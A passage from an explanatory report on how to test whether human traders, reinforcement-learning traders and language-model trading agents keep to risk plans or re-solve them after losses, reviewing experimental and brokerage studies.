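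In 1,000 runs, about 100 reach B, and the naive agent departs from its plan in all of them. The runs contain about 1,100 decisions, so the agent departs in only about 9% of decisions. A tester should count departures separately for each state, because the overall rate hides that the agent always departs at B. Seeing B at least once with 95% probability takes 29 runs. In a simulation, the tester can instead fix the random draw so that the run reaches B, as long as the agent still starts at A and plans with the true odds.

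Occasional mistakes do little to hide the difference between the agents. Suppose every agent takes the wrong action at B 5% of the time. The precommitted agent then departs from its log in about 5% of visits, and the naive agent in about 95%. Two agents take the same action in 90.5% of comparisons if their intentions match and in 9.5% if their intentions are opposite.

The fresh-start test also works in the grid world from *Two steps to risk sensitivity*. The precommitted agent keeps heading for the goal even next to the lava, but Gagne and Dayan note that an agent starting there with the same α would head for the exit.

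### What can mislead the tests

A consistent agent can change its exposure a lot when its beliefs change. Suppose an agent with constant risk aversion estimates the excess return as 6%, the average of ten years of data. If the next year's excess return is −14%, its estimate falls to 4.2%. With nine years left, it now holds an exposure of 0.65 instead of the 1.41 it would have held under its old estimate. An outsider sees the agent sell more than half its position after a loss. To allow for this, the plan log has to record what the agent will do for each estimate it might come to hold, and the newcomer in the second test needs the agent's current estimates.

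Random variation is harder to deal with when the agent is still learning, or when it is a language model that samples its answers. The remedy is to stop any training during the test and repeat each decision several times to measure how often the agent's choice changes. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) gave language models identical trading scenarios three times each, without the option of staying out of the market. One model changed its choice of asset or direction in 35% of the scenarios, and two others did so in about 90–95%. With models like these, most departures from a logged plan would be uninformative. Results also vary between runs. In one of the paper's comparisons, two identical agents on schedules 15 minutes apart ended with a loss of $88 and a gain of $21. An outcome test therefore needs duplicate runs of the same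 agent before it compares different ones.

Trading costs give an agent a reason to tolerate small deviations from its ideal exposure. If it trades only when it is more than 0.2 away, a log that doesn't account for costs will record departures that are not reversals. The same tolerance can also hide real reversals, because an agent that re-solves monthly in the standard example typically corrects its exposure by only 0.13. The newcomer needs the same holdings as the original agent, because if it had the same wealth in cash, it would have to pay trading costs to build a position the original agent already has.

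A leverage limit can reverse the sign of the exposure test's result, because a fixed-target agent at its limit has to sell after a loss. The tester can exclude decisions where the limit binds, or compare the agent with a plan that includes the limit.

People also adjust their risk aversion on purpose. If a client raises their risk aversion *a* from 2 to 3, the manager's exposure immediately falls by a third, and the plan log shows a departure at every later date. These departures come from the client's new instruction. If the client had fixed a schedule for *a* in advance, the schedule would be part of the plan and the log would show no departure.

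Language models complicate detection further because their caution can depend on the wording of the feedback they receive. *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (2026) reports that placebo feedback can make an agent sound more aware of risk, and that false audit reports can push it towards unjustified caution. If a system sends warnings after losses, an exposure test may measure the effect of the warnings.

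### When only trades are visible

An outside observer usually has no plan log and cannot restart the agent. With constant risk aversion a, the naive agent and the consistent planner both ignore their wealth when they choose an exposure, but their exposures change differently over time. In the standard example, the naive agent's exposure falls from 1.51 to 0.75 over the ten years, while the consistent planner's rises from 0.61 to 0.75. Changing a only scales each path up or down, so an observer who knows the market's parameters and knows that a is constant can tell the two agents apart without knowing its value.

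This no longer works if a might change. Let a(τ) be a consistent planner's risk aversion with τ years left. If its later exposures do not depend on wealth, it chooses

m exp(−rτ)/(s²a(τ)).

Setting a(τ) = 2 exp(−qτ) turns this into the naive agent's exposure for a = 2. A consistent planner whose risk aversion rises steadily from 0.81 to 2 over ten years therefore makes the same trades as a naive agent whose risk aversion is always 2. Cui and colleagues recall a result that a re-solving agent can also imitate the precommitted plan if its coefficient varies suitably. An observer can use trades to rule out a specific rule with a specific coefficient, but cannot show from trades alone that an agent abandoned a plan.

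The observer may not know the market's parameters either. If the average excess return is 6% a year and volatility is 20%, estimating that average from ten years of returns gives a standard error of 6.3 percentage points, which is larger than the average itself. Even an observer who knew the true parameters would need the agent's own estimate for the test, and the trades do not reveal it directly.

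Records from many accounts can provide an approximate fresh-start test. Suppose one program manages all the accounts with a = 2 and the same end date. One account opened five years ago and has fallen to 0.7, and another opened today with 0.7. If the program precommits for each account, it holds 2.28 in the old account and 1.06 in the new one. If it re-solves, it holds 1.06 in both, and if it plans consistently, it holds 0.68 in both. Accounts belonging to different people are much less informative, because people who start investing after a fall may be more or less risk-averse than those who started before it.

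### Choosing a task that separates the agents

A task can distinguish between agents only if they choose differently in it. Gagne and Dayan analysed the choices of 792 people, who had each made 200 pairs of decisions in a laboratory exercise called the two-step task. On each trial, a participant chose between two options, each of which led to one of two second-stage states with probabilities of 70% and 30%. The participant then chose between two more options, which gave a reward of 1 or 0 with probabilities that drifted over time.

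The participants' choices showed signs of caution. On average, a model with an individually fitted α described the choices slightly better than one based only on means, even after a penalty for its extra parameters. It was better for 40% of participants, many of whom had an α below 0.2. But the data could not distinguish between the re-evaluating, precommitted and nested versions of CVaR.

One likely reason is that each trial has only two possible rewards. If the odds are known, raising the chance of winning 1 never lowers the CVaR at any α. The agent therefore never strictly prefers the less likely win, and the kind of reversal seen in the two-stage tree cannot occur. In Gagne and Dayan's model, α affects the second choice only because participants are uncertain about the odds. To reveal a reversal, a task needs more than two final outcomes, and a prize on one branch must affect how the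 agent ranks its options on another.

Their analysis also shows that risk aversion can be mistaken for commitment. In a simulated series of choices, agents with α = 1 abandoned a failing but familiar option at trial 10, while more risk-averse agents with α = 0.1 kept to it until trial 13 because they knew less about the alternative. Someone using a model without risk aversion would attribute this delay to habit or slow learning, and someone looking for precommitted agents might just as easily take it for adherence to a plan.

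In *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice*, Gagne and Dayan propose examples that separate the versions better. One is the repeated gamble whose four rounds score about +0.88 under ordinary CVaR but −4 under nested CVaR. Each added round raises the first score and lowers the second, so asking people whether they want more rounds would identify users of nested CVaR. This would not separate naive agents from precommitted ones, so Gagne and Dayan also suggest a grid world in which participants can buy insurance against unlucky moves at the start. An experimenter could then compare what participants pay for insurance with what they later do.

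### People who plan to stop after losses

The most direct evidence on people comes from *Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice* (Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues, 2023), which compares plans with behaviour at a brokerage and in a series of experiments. The brokerage data cover 187,521 traders in more than 150 countries between June 2013 and August 2015, and about 15.6 million positions, mostly leveraged bets on exchange rates. When opening a position, every trader had to set a loss and a gain at which the brokerage would close it automatically. These initial limits record the trader's plan for each position, though traders could later move the limits or close the position themselves.

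Of the traders, 46% most often set the loss limit closer to the purchase price than the gain limit, which Heimer and colleagues call a "loss-exit" plan. Another 32% most often did the reverse, and 22% most often kept the default of equal distances. Traders most often responded to a losing position by moving the loss limit further away, and to a winning one by closing it by hand before it reached the gain limit. Allowing for leverage, the median position opened with a gain limit 3.9 percentage points wider than its loss limit, and closed with a loss limit 5.5 points wider than its gain limit.

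These traders might have learned something from the price movements. Heimer and colleagues consider this less of a problem than in other markets because half of the positions lasted less than 3.6 hours, but the records contain no direct measure of beliefs. Their experiments remove the doubt by using a fair coin. Across all the experiments there were 2,621 participants, and the main one had 295, divided into three groups:

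- Ninety-seven people could stake 50 cents on a single toss.
- Ninety-nine could do so up to 26 times in a row and stop whenever they liked.
- Ninety-nine faced the same 26 rounds but first had to set a gain limit and a loss limit, which were binding.

In the group with binding limits, 84% of those who chose to play had a loss-exit plan and 7% had the opposite. Their average gain limit was $7.99 and their average loss limit $4.20. The people who could decide as they went along behaved quite differently:

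| | Binding plans | Decisions made along the way |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of playing beyond round three, after winning the first toss compared with losing it | 12 points higher | 27 points lower |
| Chance of finishing with a gain | 39.5% | 48.1% |
| Chance of finishing with a loss | 48.6% | 35.8% |
| Skewness of final results | positive | negative |

The plans would have produced frequent small losses and occasional large gains, but the actual decisions produced frequent small gains and occasional large losses. Because the comparison is between two groups, it combines the plan log with the outcome test at the group level and does not show which individuals changed their minds.

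In a further experiment, 149 people set their limits before they knew whether the limits would bind, which gave them a reason to answer honestly. Among those who reached a limit that turned out not to bind, 80.7% went on to take more risk.

Some people seem to have foreseen this. About 95% of the group with binding limits chose to play, compared with 82% of those who could not commit themselves, which is consistent with some of the second group staying out because they distrusted their later decisions. But people were just as willing to play with limits they could override as with binding ones, which Heimer and colleagues call an "illusion of commitment". The people who stayed out could have biased the comparison of plans and behaviour, so they repeated it assuming that all of those people would have had loss-exit plans, and the difference remained.

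### Why this is not evidence of CVaR or variance preferences

The participants departed from their plans, but at least four in five accepted the first toss when they could play on, whereas an agent that maximises CVaR with α below 1, or the mean minus a variance penalty, would never have started. As in the fair casino, this is true whether the agent is naive, precommitted or consistent.

The direction of the departures also suggests that naive CVaR optimisation does not explain them. A naive CVaR agent ignores sums already won or lost, so it would have been as likely to continue after a gain as after a loss. Heimer and colleagues show that models which reweight probabilities but have no reference point cannot produce the pattern they observed, and CVaR is one of these models.

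In this study, cumulative prospect theory, the model behind Barberis's casino gambler, fits best. In the theory, people overweight the small chance of a large gain that a loss-exit plan creates. To test this explanation, the study had 148 other people choose between a sum of money and two single lotteries. One lottery had the skewness that the plans would have produced, and the other had the skewness that actual behaviour produced. About 76% chose a lottery, and 77% of these preferred the one that resembled the plans. A preference for skewness could explain this, but the mean-variance criterion cannot, because it ignores skewness.

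Another of their results makes it doubtful that people simply re-solved a stable objective of any kind. They let 160 people play the first round, then asked them to set limits on their total gain and loss instead of asking whether to play another round. These participants again set gain limits well above their loss limits, both after winning and after losing. The available choices were the same under either question, so a naive agent would have chosen the same way whichever it was asked. At least some of the departures therefore seem to depend on what people were attending to when they decided.

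None of these experiments is a complete fresh-start test, which would compare people who had lost with newcomers given the same balance and number of remaining rounds. If the newcomers chose differently, the experience of losing would itself affect choices, and re-solving a problem based only on wealth and time would not explain the behaviour.

### Trading agents built on language models

Language models that trade or gamble sometimes respond to losses much as people do. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) had six models play a slot machine that lost them 10% of each stake on average. When the models could choose their stakes, the share of their balance they staked rose by an average of 58% after a single loss. When the stake was fixed at $10, it rose by 10%. Most of this smaller rise occurred because the loss reduced the balance, since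 $10 is 10% of $100 but 11% of $90. The reduced balance alone does not explain the larger rise among models that chose their own stakes.

In another part of the study, one model went bankrupt in 5% of games when it chose its stake once and had to keep it, and in 85% when it could choose again every round. These results do not compare commitment with re-solving, because the single choice restricted the stake but did not set a plan for wins and losses. Many of the fixed-stake games also involved no betting. In a separate task where Lee and colleagues asked the models to set their own profit goals, the models raised the goal during play in nearly half of the games. An agent with a fixed money target stops when it reaches the target instead of raising it.

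The design cannot identify naive re-optimisation of CVaR or mean-variance, because the models had neither objective and an agent with either one would have refused to play a losing game. A model that raised its goal did revise what it had said earlier, but without repeated answers to the same question, the revision could be random.

In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) placed agents built on fourteen language models in a simulated market with one stock and interest-bearing cash for twenty trading periods. The agents were more likely to sell when the stock's price was above their average purchase price, a tendency known as the disposition effect. This remained true after they controlled for one of the confounds, each agent's own price forecasts, so a belief that the price would fall does not fully explain the sales.

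Their agents, which were instructed to maximise earnings with no penalty for risk, also wrote their intentions for later rounds in a file. One could compare each file with the next round's orders, but the files contain general strategies rather than an action for every possible price and holding. An agent that sold after a gain might have planned to do so from the start, as a precommitted mean-variance agent does, so this design can't identify naive re-optimisation either.

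In live use, agents' position sizes may respond very little to their results. Barton and colleagues, who operate the platforms they study, followed several hundred user-created agents that traded perpetual futures between June and August 2026, mostly with simulated money. The risk setting each user chose largely determined leverage, and recent profits and losses had no comparable effect. Median leverage was five times in both calm and turbulent markets.

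Barton and colleagues found no abandoned plan in 131 exits where the agent had attached a stop-loss and a profit target to its position. They attribute this to the order system rather than the model, so it is weak evidence that the agents plan consistently. Another agent held 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy text that was no longer in force, because the text was still in its memory. A fresh-start test might classify that agent as precommitted, although nobody had asked it to keep the old strategy. The agents followed loosely worded strategies and had no stated risk objective, so the records cannot show whether any of them re-solved one.

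Two other studies each contain part of a suitable test. *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* (2026) tests whether agents keep their trading style after losses, comparing 16 strongly loss-averse agents with 16 weakly loss-averse ones. Across four models, the agents' decisions to keep or change style generally agreed with their degree of loss aversion. But an agent that keeps its style after a loss may be following its plan or departing from it, and the comparison does not distinguish the two. *Agent-Based Simulation of a Financial Market with Large Language Models* (2025) places a model in a situation with a given gain or loss and records a single decision. This is close to the newcomer's half of a fresh-start test, though the newcomer would need to have no purchase history of its own. The other half would require an agent that had traded its way into the same situation.

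Trained reinforcement learning traders are easier to copy and restart, but the first two tests may reveal little about them. A trained policy that sees only the current state necessarily acts as a newcomer would, and it cannot depart from its plan because its plan is the policy itself. It could be naive only if it solved a new problem while trading. In Moghimi and colleagues' option-selling experiment, the inconsistency came from discounting.

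None of these designs could identify naive re-optimisation of a static risk objective, but a small experiment with a language model could. The experimenter would state the objective, for instance CVaR with α = 0.1, describe the two-stage tree and ask the model for an action at both A and B. Once the model had reached B, the experimenter would ask it to choose again, and would also pose the same choice in a new conversation that began at B. Repeating each question would show how much the answers vary by chance. A model that usually planned to go left at B, but went right both on reaching B and in the new conversation, would have shown the naive pattern. The experimenter would still need to check that the model could calculate a CVaR, because a model that miscalculated at A could produce the same answers.
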